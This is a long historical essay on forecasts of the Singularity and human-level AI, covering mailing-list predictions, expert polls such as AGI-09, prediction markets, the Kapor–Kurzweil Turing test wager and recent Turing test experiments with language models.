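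Using such a number means accounting for the chance that its conditions fail. If the chance of a Singularity by 2020 is 95 per cent provided that no catastrophe intervenes, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, the overall chance is about 86 per cent.

By January 2002 other subscribers were already confused about what Yudkowsky had predicted. In *When Singularity?*, Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) wrote that he had thought Yudkowsky's date was 2006, but had searched the archive and found that a year earlier the prediction was "between 2008 and 2025". He seems to have misread "from 2025 to 2008", which described a change of mind. Yudkowsky did not recall the prediction, and gave his current range as 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

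He later explained that he had chosen the outer dates by starting with his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outwards until it no longer seemed very likely that the Singularity would fall outside them. Ranges made this way are often too narrow, because people anchor on their first guess.

### Other dates from the lists

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who worked on internet routers, claimed in 1996 that the Singularity would come no later than 2006. He repeated the claim in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (2001), and added that he had also advised people to disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance.

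In January 2002 Clemmensen admitted that his date of 2006 was arbitrary, since in 1996 he had simply said "within ten years", but he still thought it was correct. He suggested that change might be exponential, in which case most people would not see the evidence until the Singularity was nearly upon them, or that the world's computers might already be powerful enough for a single breakthrough, by one person or a small group, to set it off without warning. Either account would explain why nothing much seemed to be happening in 2002, but it would explain the same thing in 2010 or 2015, so neither is a reason to pick 2006.

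Clemmensen also observed that everyone he knew of who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier, towards his own. Yudkowsky had done so, and Dani Eder soon would. AI Impacts lists a 1993 argument by Eder for 2035, based on computer speed and the growth of the world's population, whereas his 2003 calculation gave 2015 to 2030. Still, forecasters who can see that their revisions keep going in one direction should make the rest of the revision at once. These forecasters hadn't, which suggests they were following one another or were slow to act on their own arguments.

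In October 2000 Andrew Lias told the Extropians that an intelligence explosion might happen by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow, and that it was foolish to assert that it would happen before a given time. Leitl thought this too harsh. Barring a major war, an abrupt change in the climate or an asteroid, he considered tomorrow extremely unlikely, expected the probability to rise quickly to a peak slightly after 2020, and said he would be "genuinely surprised" if nothing had happened before 2050. He gave no percentages, but his forecast is more informative than a single year because it gives both the peak and a rough limit for the tail.

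Spike Jones, another regular, wrote in October 2001 that he expected a hard takeoff in about fifty more years. In an earlier message, quoted by Molloy in January 2001, he had put his chance of living to see the Singularity at about 60 per cent. He had been restricting his calories for 23 years by then, so he was no longer young. The two estimates are consistent only if he expected an unusually long life or gave a fair amount of probability to dates well before 2051, and we can't tell which from his fifty-year estimate.

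Ian Pearson, a futurist at British Telecom, gave dates nearly as early as Yudkowsky's. In June 2002 the Extropians discussed a quotation in which Pearson claimed to have an early design for a machine that could be 50 billion times as intelligent as a person, with a target date of 2010. Finney suspected a transcription error, because Pearson had written elsewhere that computers would match people in overall intelligence by 2015 and approach the limits of physics by 2048.

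Finney then checked Pearson's short-range predictions, which included AI doctors by 2001, and robot talk-show hosts and a Barbie that demanded money for clothes by 2003. He judged that about a third of the predictions for 2002 and 2003 were coming true, mostly as demonstrations or small projects. An older version of the timeline, from 1997, predicted ten medical advances by 2001, and Finney did not think any of them had arrived on a wide scale. This record is a reason to expect Pearson's dates to be too early, though it doesn't prove that 2015 was wrong. Few of the other forecasters had made enough short-range predictions to be checked the same way.

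The table puts these statements next to those of the better-known forecasters.

| Who, and when | Event | Date or range | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | "Surprised" if outside the range |
| Clemmensen, 1996, repeated 2001 | Singularity | By 2006 | None; called the date arbitrary |
| Leitl, October 2000 | Singularity | Peak slightly after 2020 | "Genuinely surprised" if not before 2050 |
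| Yudkowsky, January 2001 | Singularity | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | None |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | Singularity | 2005–2020, peak 2008–2010 | About 90% |
| Jones, October 2001 | Hard takeoff | About 2051 | None for the date; 60% that he would live to see the Singularity |
| Yudkowsky, January 2002 | Singularity | 2005–2020, likelier 2008–2015 | None |
| Pearson, as reported in 2002 | Computers equal people in overall intelligence | 2015 | None |
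| Kurzweil, 2002 and 2005 | Turing test; Singularity | 2029; 2045 | None |
| Bostrom, March 2008 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Less than 50% |

Only two people attached a probability to a date. Yudkowsky's figures imply about 95 per cent by 2020, while Bostrom gave less than 50 per cent by 2033. Even Bostrom's statement is loose, since it is consistent with an estimate of 45 per cent or 5 per cent.

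### Four polls

Between 2005 and 2009 several people surveyed groups for their forecasts. William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation consulted 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. He asked them when each of 76 advances would arrive, and published the medians in an appendix to Bainbridge and Roco's *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (2006). The contributors expected a personal AI adviser that understood its user's emotions by 2025, a complete map of the connections in the human brain by 2050, and a computational account of people's beliefs and desires by 2070. They put machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" at 2085, later than anything else on the list. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, few of them worked in AI. Most seem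 to have come from government, national laboratories, universities and companies.

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the summer project that launched the field. Participants answered a seven-question poll that included "When will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41 per cent chose "More than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "Never". The remaining 18 per cent chose earlier dates.

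It is unclear how many people answered, or who they were. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described them as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, a later director of MIRI, thought many were probably college students, and the organisers had used money from DARPA to bring in several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students. The veterans of the 1956 project who spoke at the conference also disagreed with one another. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056, Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then, and Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off.

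Bruce Klein's online poll of August 2007, which asked "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", got by far the most replies, 888. About half gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports that the replies came from "friends" of an unspecified kind. Müller and Bostrom noted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that Klein was then with the Singularity Institute and the AI company Novamente. His friends were therefore probably more interested in AI, and more hopeful about it, than most people.

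The number of replies does not help with this. Klein did not draw his 888 respondents at random, so a larger number of replies only gives a more precise measure of what his friends thought. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error on a result of 50 per cent would have been about 3 percentage points, compared with about 21 points for a random sample of 21 people.

The most careful of the four took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-like abilities. Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the rest led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research.

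The survey asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of about eight), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. For each milestone, participants gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent confident of reaching it. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers for the Turing test as a 10 per cent chance by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The late tail is longer, with 35 years between the 50 and 90 per cent dates and 20 between the 10 and 50 per cent dates.

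The participants disagreed even about the order of the other milestones. They accepted that superhuman AI would not come first, but one thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its mental superiority to pass the test. Another said that advances in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader. For these people, "human-level AI" meant several events that might be years apart, so a single date could apply to only one of them. Some, however, expected the later milestones to arrive together. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a summary posted on the technology site Slashdot, a reader called destinyland counted seven who predicted Nobel-level AI within twenty years, five of whom expected superhuman AI along with it.

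The researchers also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. The dates changed by only a few years, though a typing error led some participants to read the figure as $1 billion. Several thought so much money would slow the work because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. This is close to McCarthy's view that the field was waiting for ideas. However, McCarthy concluded that nobody could give a date, while most of these participants gave fairly near ones.

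| Poll | Who answered | What they dated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts, few in AI | Power and knowledge to build a machine equivalent to the brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Unknown number at an academic AI conference | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 "friends" | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | About half before 2050 |
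| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |

### Why the polls disagree

Goertzel and his co-authors thought their results broadly agreed with AI@50 and Klein's poll, because in all three a significant number of informed people expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. That is a generous reading of AI@50, where at least 82 per cent of respondents did not expect it then. Their published paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), concludes more modestly that most of the experts they assessed expected human-level AI within the coming decades, and that the possibility deserved serious consideration.

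Part of the disagreement comes from who was asked. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to be too optimistic. People who think AGI is close are more likely to find it worth working on, and people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers also work on the problem most directly and may know more about it. Nobody knows how much of the difference is bias and how much is knowledge, so one can't correct their forecasts by simply adding a few decades. Selection also affects sceptics, since an academic who thought AGI was centuries away would have had little reason to attend AGI-09.

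The questions differed too. A machine might pass a Turing test by holding an ordinary conversation, especially a short one. When participants at AGI-09 asked which version was meant, the researchers told them to think of an hour-long test rather than a five-minute one. "Every aspect of human intelligence" is a much harder standard. Muehlhauser suspected that some people at AI@50 took it to include consciousness, which would explain some of the "Never" answers, since a person can believe that machines will do all human work but never be conscious. Bainbridge's wording was easier than the others in one respect, because it required only that the power and knowledge to build the machine exist. His respondents still gave the latest median, 2085, so the wording alone cannot explain it.

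The four polls differ in their respondents, wording and year, so we cannot tell how much each difference affected the dates. A later survey comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. In 2016 researchers contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance within 45 years that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, it was about 120 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. Both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. The change of wording moved the date by about 75 years, more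 than the gap between AGI-09 and Bainbridge.

Asking experts about past progress can produce even later dates. Starting around 2012, Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Apart from subfields that had already passed human level, nearly all the answers were below 10 per cent. At 10 per cent every twenty years, the whole distance would take 200 years. Experts know more about their field's past than its future, but this method assumes that progress is steady and that people can judge what fraction of an unknown distance they have covered. The 2016 survey included similar questions, and on a first look the answers did not imply such long times.

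The polls also give little guidance on how uncertain a reader should be. Three of the four collected dates without probabilities. AGI-09 collected probabilities, but its figures are medians of the individual answers, so they show how unsure a typical participant was but not how much participants disagreed. Someone who trusted all 21 participants equally would need a wider spread than 2020 to 2075. One participant also seems to have used "best guess" to mean something other than a 50 per cent chance, an ambiguity also found throughout the mailing lists.

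Agreement in a poll also doesn't show that the respondents can forecast AI. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists and AI researchers when human-level AI would arrive, and their median answer was in fifty years. At AI@50, thirty-four years later, the median was more than fifty years. Opinion can also shift quickly. In the surveys that AI Impacts tabulates, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported a median of 2050 from a poll of 35 people at a conference in Oxford. They called it a small study of a self-selected group and said it "doesn't prove anything in particular".

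The polls are more useful as a check on the most confident individuals. The people at AGI-09 had about as much reason to be optimistic as any group of researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020. In 2001 Yudkowsky had given about 95 per cent to a full Singularity by the same year. Some of that gap reflects the eight years in between, when nothing of the kind happened, but the specialists put most of their probability on dates after 2020, to which he had given only about 5 per cent.

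## Wagers and market prices on the date

Forecasters on a mailing list lost nothing by being wrong. In a wager the loser pays, which discourages people from overstating their confidence, and the two sides must agree beforehand on what counts as winning. A wager can also change minds. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), a Wired feature, recalled that in 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the sceptic Julian Simon that five metals would rise in price within ten years. Their prices fell by almost half, and according to the feature, the bet had more influence than anything Simon wrote.

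The odds also give information about probability. Someone who risks $10 to win $30 breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 25 per cent, so a person who takes the bet for the money must think the chance is higher than that. A prediction market applies the same principle to many people, who trade a contract that pays, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 28 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is 40 per cent has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. If buying and selling balance at 28 cents, one can read the price as a rough probability of 28 per cent. Hanson called such contracts "idea futures" and wanted to use them to guide research funding.

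### The price of a nanotechnology prize

From spring 1999 until 2001, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, ran a market on when somebody would win its Feynman Grand Prize. According to the institute, two entrepreneurs set up the $250,000 prize in 1996. To win, a team had to build two devices. One was a robot arm that fitted inside a cube 100 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and could make 1,000 movements a second, accurate to a tenth of a nanometre. The other was an adding machine for 8-bit numbers that fitted inside a cube half as wide.

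*Singularity When?* (Hibbert, 2002) gave a bid and an ask price for each of three dates. The bid is the most that anyone currently offers to pay for a contract, and the ask is the least that anyone will sell one for. The midpoint is the usual estimate of the probability.

| Prize won by | Bid | Ask | Implied chance | Chance added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25 | 30 | About 28% | About 28 points |
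| 2015 | 40 | 50 | 45% | About 17 points |
| 2020 | 65 | 75 | 70% | 25 points |

That leaves a 30 per cent chance that it happens after 2020 or never. If the cumulative chance rose evenly between 2015 and 2020, it reached one half in about 2016. These three prices therefore give a median and a rough idea of the chance of a late arrival, which hardly anyone on the mailing lists provided.

Interest complicates prices for distant dates, however. At 5 per cent interest, 40 cents saved in 2001 would grow to about a dollar by 2020. Someone trading for cash should therefore pay no more than 40 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in 2020, even if the event is certain, unless the market pays interest on the money it holds. Traders in this market were offering 65, so they were probably not giving up interest, perhaps because they were playing for points. Playing for points would make the price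 easier to read as a probability, but a careless trader would also have had less to lose.

A second market, the Foresight Exchange, used play money and was based on Hanson's idea. In 1996 Finney created a claim there to estimate when the same prize would be won (Finney 2002). For the first couple of years the estimate was between the late 2020s and 2030. From 1999 it stayed around 2020 or slightly earlier, and in March 2002 it was 2018. The two markets gave roughly similar dates, but both attracted people interested in nanotechnology, so their traders may have shared an optimism about it.

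Finney brought up the prize in a discussion of the Singularity. He suspected that building the two devices would take nearly Singularity-level technology, or that anyone who could build them would be so far along that the Singularity was "just around the corner". The prize had the advantage of rules that specified exactly what a winner had to build, whereas the Singularity had no agreed test.

The prize's market price indicates the odds of a Singularity only if the two arrive at about the same time. They might not, because chemists could build a very small arm without any help from AI, or programmers could build a very capable AI that ran on ordinary chips. Suppose a trader in 2001 gave the prize a 70 per cent chance of being won by 2020, and thought the Singularity had a 50 per cent chance by then if somebody won the prize and a 10 per cent chance if nobody did. The overall chance of a Singularity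 by 2020 would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38 per cent. Finney could get only the 70 per cent from the market and had to guess the other two numbers.

Nobody has won the prize. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page lists the 2025 winners of its annual prizes and still describes the Grand Prize as one that "will be awarded". One miss doesn't prove that 70 per cent was a bad estimate, since an event with that probability should fail to happen three times in ten. The miss counts more against using the prize as a stand-in for progress in AI, because by 2026 machines could pass for human in short text conversations, but the arm and the adder still did not exist.

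### Newstrom's offer

Finney was replying to another subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, who had offered to bet $10,000 that the Singularity would not occur by 1 January 2010, provided the two sides could agree on a definition. Newstrom would bet with as many people as wanted to. Finney answered with the market figures but did not take the bet, and there is no known record of anyone else accepting it.

At even odds, the bet made sense for anyone who thought a Singularity before 2010 was more likely than not. That included Clemmensen, who expected one by 2006. Yudkowsky's case is less clear. He thought 2008 to 2015 was the most likely period, but he could still have put the chance of a Singularity before 2010 below 50 per cent.

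Even someone who was sure of an early date also had a good reason to refuse, since $10,000 might be worth very little after a Singularity. Machines might have made everything cheap, or everyone might be dead. Let *p* be the chance of a Singularity before the deadline, and *v* the fraction of its present value that a dollar would keep afterwards. The believer gains $10,000 × *v* with probability *p* and loses $10,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so the bet breaks even when *p* = 1/(1 + *v*). This is 50 per cent if money keeps all its value and about 91 per cent if it keeps a tenth.

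On the same assumption, Newstrom could have thought a Singularity by 2010 was 90 per cent likely and still expected to profit, because he would lose only when the money hardly mattered. There's no reason to believe he thought it that likely, but his bet would have made sense either way, so we can learn little about the probability from his offer or the lack of takers.

One way round the problem is for the sceptic to pay first. Newstrom could have paid a believer $10,000 in 2002 and received $20,000 in 2010 if there had been no Singularity. The believer would then have had the money while it was still useful. But Newstrom would have had to trust someone who expected never to repay it and might well have spent it.

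Newstrom's condition about agreeing on a definition was another obstacle. Vinge and Kurzweil meant such different things by the Singularity that they could have looked at the same world in 2010 and disagreed about who had won. A later wager, against human-level AI by 2029, tried to avoid this by listing tasks, such as converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer could check. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described how they and other experts raised the wager to $500,000 and offered it to Elon Musk, who did not reply.

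### Kapor against Kurzweil

The best-known wager of the period was about the Turing test. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. It was the first bet of the Long Bets Foundation, a new offshoot of the Long Now Foundation. *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002) lists the stakes as $20,000. Wired reported $10,000, which may have been each man's share. The winnings go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does, so the wager avoids the question of what money will be worth to the winner personally.

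Kapor argued that a judge may ask about anything in human experience, and that a machine has no body, senses, feelings or awareness to draw on. He could imagine a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, because those depend on stored facts. But he thought most of what people know about living in the world is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. A machine that learned by reading would therefore never acquire this knowledge, and "a smart judge bent on exposing it" would succeed. He also doubted that the brain was a kind of computer, and pointed out that earlier generations had compared it to a telephone switchboard.

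Kurzweil replied that the brain does all of this, emotion included, and that engineers would understand the brain well enough to copy it before 2029. He again cited the growth of hardware and the small size of the genome. The machine would then need an education, which it could get quickly by reading. If it needed a body, a simulated one would do. He agreed with Kapor that responding properly to emotion was the hardest part, but thought this made the test a good one. In his view, no set of tricks could pass a properly designed Turing test without fully human intelligence.

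A committee mostly decides what "properly designed" means. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), each man appoints one member, who may be himself, and the two members choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who are strangers to the judges and compete with the machine to seem human. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, so one trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A session needs at least three trials. The foils must have no genetic or machine enhancement, and all the candidates may invent their life stories.

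At the end of a trial, each judge decides whether each candidate is human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The machine has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median rank at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

Kurzweil wins if a machine passes before the end of 2029. He may call for an earlier session if he finds the money for it, but the Long Now Foundation need not hold more than two before the final one.

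With only three judges, luck matters a good deal. If each judge has a one in five chance of mistaking a machine for a person, the machine will fool two or more of them in about 10 per cent of trials, and will do so at least once in three trials about 28 per cent of the time. The rules don't state how many trials in a session the machine must pass. The ranking requirement makes a fluke less likely, but a perfect imitator could also fail it. If the judges could not tell the four candidates apart, the machine would finish in the top two about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour.

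The bet is also weak evidence of how likely either man thought the outcome was. Finney (2002), in *Long Bets Foundation*, complained that two people's willingness to bet at even odds gives almost no information about the probability. Kurzweil presumably put it above 50 per cent and Kapor below, but their estimates could have been 51 and 49 or 99 and 1. Even those limits are uncertain, because the money goes to charity and a person might bet just to publicise an argument. Finney wanted Long Bets to run a market alongside each wager so that outsiders could bet on who would win.

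### What recent Turing tests show about the bet

The bet was still open in December 2026. In 2014, the organisers of a contest made the first prominent claim that a program had passed the Turing test, for a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. Kurzweil could have tried to claim victory, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

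The results since then are much stronger. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36 per cent of the time when it was given only a brief instruction to seem human. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so they could usually recognise a weak imitation.

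The researchers then ran a fifteen-minute version, in which interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59 per cent of games. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 73 per cent, which was for a different model. Llama 3.1 gives a better comparison because it played the same persona at both lengths. Among people recruited through the online platform Prolific, its score fell from 65 to 56 per cent. With about 150 games in each group, that difference could easily be chance. It could also mean that extra time helps the judges, and the bet gives them eight times as long as the fifteen-minute version did.

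Other studies used different designs. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model passed in Finnish, partly because participants often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. The 17 people in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) talked in groups with several machines and could still pick them out, perhaps because the machines wrote messages more than three times as long. Machines did far worse in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, but that result doesn't help Kapor because the bet allows only text.

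| Test | Judges | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil's rules | 3, chosen by a committee | Text, two hours with each of four candidates | Not settled |
| Jones and Bergen, short version | 284 students and online workers | Text, five minutes with a person and a machine | GPT-4.5 preferred to the human in 73% of games |
| Jones and Bergen, long version | 205 online workers | Text, fifteen minutes with a person and a machine | GPT-5 preferred in 59% |
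| *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* | 17 people | Text, group discussions | People identified the machines with high confidence |
| *Human or Machine?* | Listeners | Speech, in English and Chinese | In English, best system passed as human 38% of the time, human speakers 87% |

These experiments count against Kapor's main argument. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies in Jones and Bergen's study. They suggest this is because the models have learned from the large amount people have written about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Any tacit knowledge the models still lack did not give them away in fifteen minutes.

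Kurzweil's claim about tricks has not held up well either, at least for short tests. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The persona mattered greatly, though it added nothing to what the model knew. The score of 73 per cent is also a strange success because, as *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out, a perfect imitator should do no better than 50 per cent. An interrogator who knew about the 73 per cent could have reversed every choice and been right 73 per cent of the time.

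The bet's judges would probably be harder to fool. The committee can choose people who know how language models behave, and Kapor has good reason to ask for them. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions. Few people did this, but an expert with two hours would surely try it. But the models in these studies are older than the best ones of December 2026, and Kurzweil has three more years for models to improve.

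Outsiders now supply the probabilities that Finney wanted. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) showed 85 per cent in October 2025, from 525 forecasters. A play-money market called *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had stood at 60 per cent that July. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the second question depends on the Long Now Foundation announcing a winner. Somebody has to organise the trials first, and commenters on Manifold's *AGI When?* have suggested that no company may train a model to lie about being human well enough to pass. Kapor could also concede without a test. The price on this bet therefore depends partly on guesses about what the bettors and the AI companies will do.

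## Reasons given for distrusting near dates

People could doubt a near date without checking the calculation behind it. Some pointed out that AI researchers had wrongly predicted near dates before. Others suspected forecasters of choosing dates they would live to see, or worried that a missed date would discredit everyone who took the subject seriously. A few denied that smarter machines would change the world as quickly as Vinge expected.

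These doubts support different conclusions. If AI is harder than a forecaster thinks, the forecast should move later. If nobody can judge how hard it is, the forecast should cover a wider range of dates, which makes a late arrival more likely without ruling out an early one.

### The record of failed forecasts

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for this, but in the same talk he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which turned out to take forty.

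In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eleven years his estimate moved about fifteen years later, and he still expected AI in about twenty years.

Lias was referring to this history in October 2000 when he told the Extropians that the field had "repeatedly embarrassed itself" and that many outsiders now considered it a joke. He did not conclude that AI was remote, noting that forecasters also underestimate progress. His example was the science-fiction writers who predicted colonies on the Moon by 2000 but never imagined a small computer.

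Leitl replied that people can assign probabilities to a date they do not know, and Lias agreed the next day. Lias said he had deliberately put an absurdly pessimistic guess and an absurdly optimistic one on either side of 2020, and that he too would be surprised if nothing had happened by 2050. He only wanted to keep open a possibility that Vinge had raised. If the brain was 100,000 or a million times more complex than people thought, copying its intelligence might be possible in principle but never happen.

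Bostrom had made a similar point that year in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. Some past predictions had been wrong, but he did not think this was a good reason to conclude that nobody would ever build AI. He thought it was at least as unwarranted to assume that AI would take thousands of years as to assume that it was close.

Past forecasts were also less overoptimistic than their reputation suggests. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the famous ones to their sources and found that people often exaggerate them. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently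 denied saying it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, 27 per cent of the researchers expected human-level AI within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty.

Some of the first AI researchers were optimistic because they believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the principles of all intelligent behaviour. By the mid-1970s most of them had seen how hard the general problem was and had become careful. A later search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, all based on trends in computer speed. So a forecaster in 2000 who reasoned from computer speed was not repeating the mistake about chess, but could have been making a different one.

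Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to quantify how much the failures should count. It says that after *n* failures in *n* tries, the chance that the next try succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2001 was one failed try, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(46 + *m*). That gives 10 per cent by 2006, 29 per cent by 2020, 50 per cent by 2047 and 90 per cent by 2415. McCarthy's estimate, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", covers nearly the same range.

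The rule depends only on the number of tries, so 1956 counts as much as 2001. Moravec would have objected, because he thought researchers had spent the early decades on computers with the power of an insect's brain. If only the eleven years from 1990 count, the same rule gives a 61 per cent chance by 2020, with a median of 2013. The record is therefore a strong argument against near dates only if the early attempts had a real chance of working.

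### Counting the forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives broader evidence of how forecasters behave than a few notorious quotations can. It draws on 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range, so Yudkowsky's "2005 to 2020" would become 2012. This made the forecasts comparable but threw away what people had said about their own uncertainty.

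The forecasts varied widely, and experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33. Some people attribute this cluster to self-interest. They argue that predicting AI in twenty years makes a researcher's work seem important, but the prediction can't be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

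Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that people develop good judgement when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades, and the event happens only once.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between grind and insight. Grind is work that needs only effort and money, and managers can estimate fairly well how long it will take. Insight means new ideas, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which had by then gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anyone who forecasts AI from computer speed, as Bostrom did in 1998, treats it as grind. Armstrong and Sotala would accept such a forecast only if the forecaster had shown that AI needed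 no new insights, and many had not tried to. This is the software objection again, but here it counts against the precision of the date, because an insight could also come early.

#### The misread column

The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for forecasts that relied on "expert authority", with 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

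Grace also published a recount by Armstrong that grouped forecasters by occupation. The table shows his percentages beside median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned, 65-forecast version of the collection. The medians cover only forecasts made since 2000.

| Group | Median date | Share predicting 10 to 25 years ahead | Share predicting more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
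| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and the people most enthusiastic about general AI gave some of the earliest dates. But the medians for futurists and for everyone else each come from only six people.

Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, admitted the mistake but still thought experts were poor at predicting when AI would arrive, because they disagreed with one another, many of their past predictions had failed, and the psychology of expertise gave no reason to expect better. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and again found experts generally overconfident.

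#### Old forecasts and new ones

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 forecasts that had already failed had a similar spread of predicted waiting times to the whole collection, and took this as a sign that recent forecasters were making the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the 1980 forecasts have failed, but only the ten-year forecasts from 2000 have. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts were. Failed forecasts should therefore be shorter on average than the rest, even if people's forecasting habits haven't changed.

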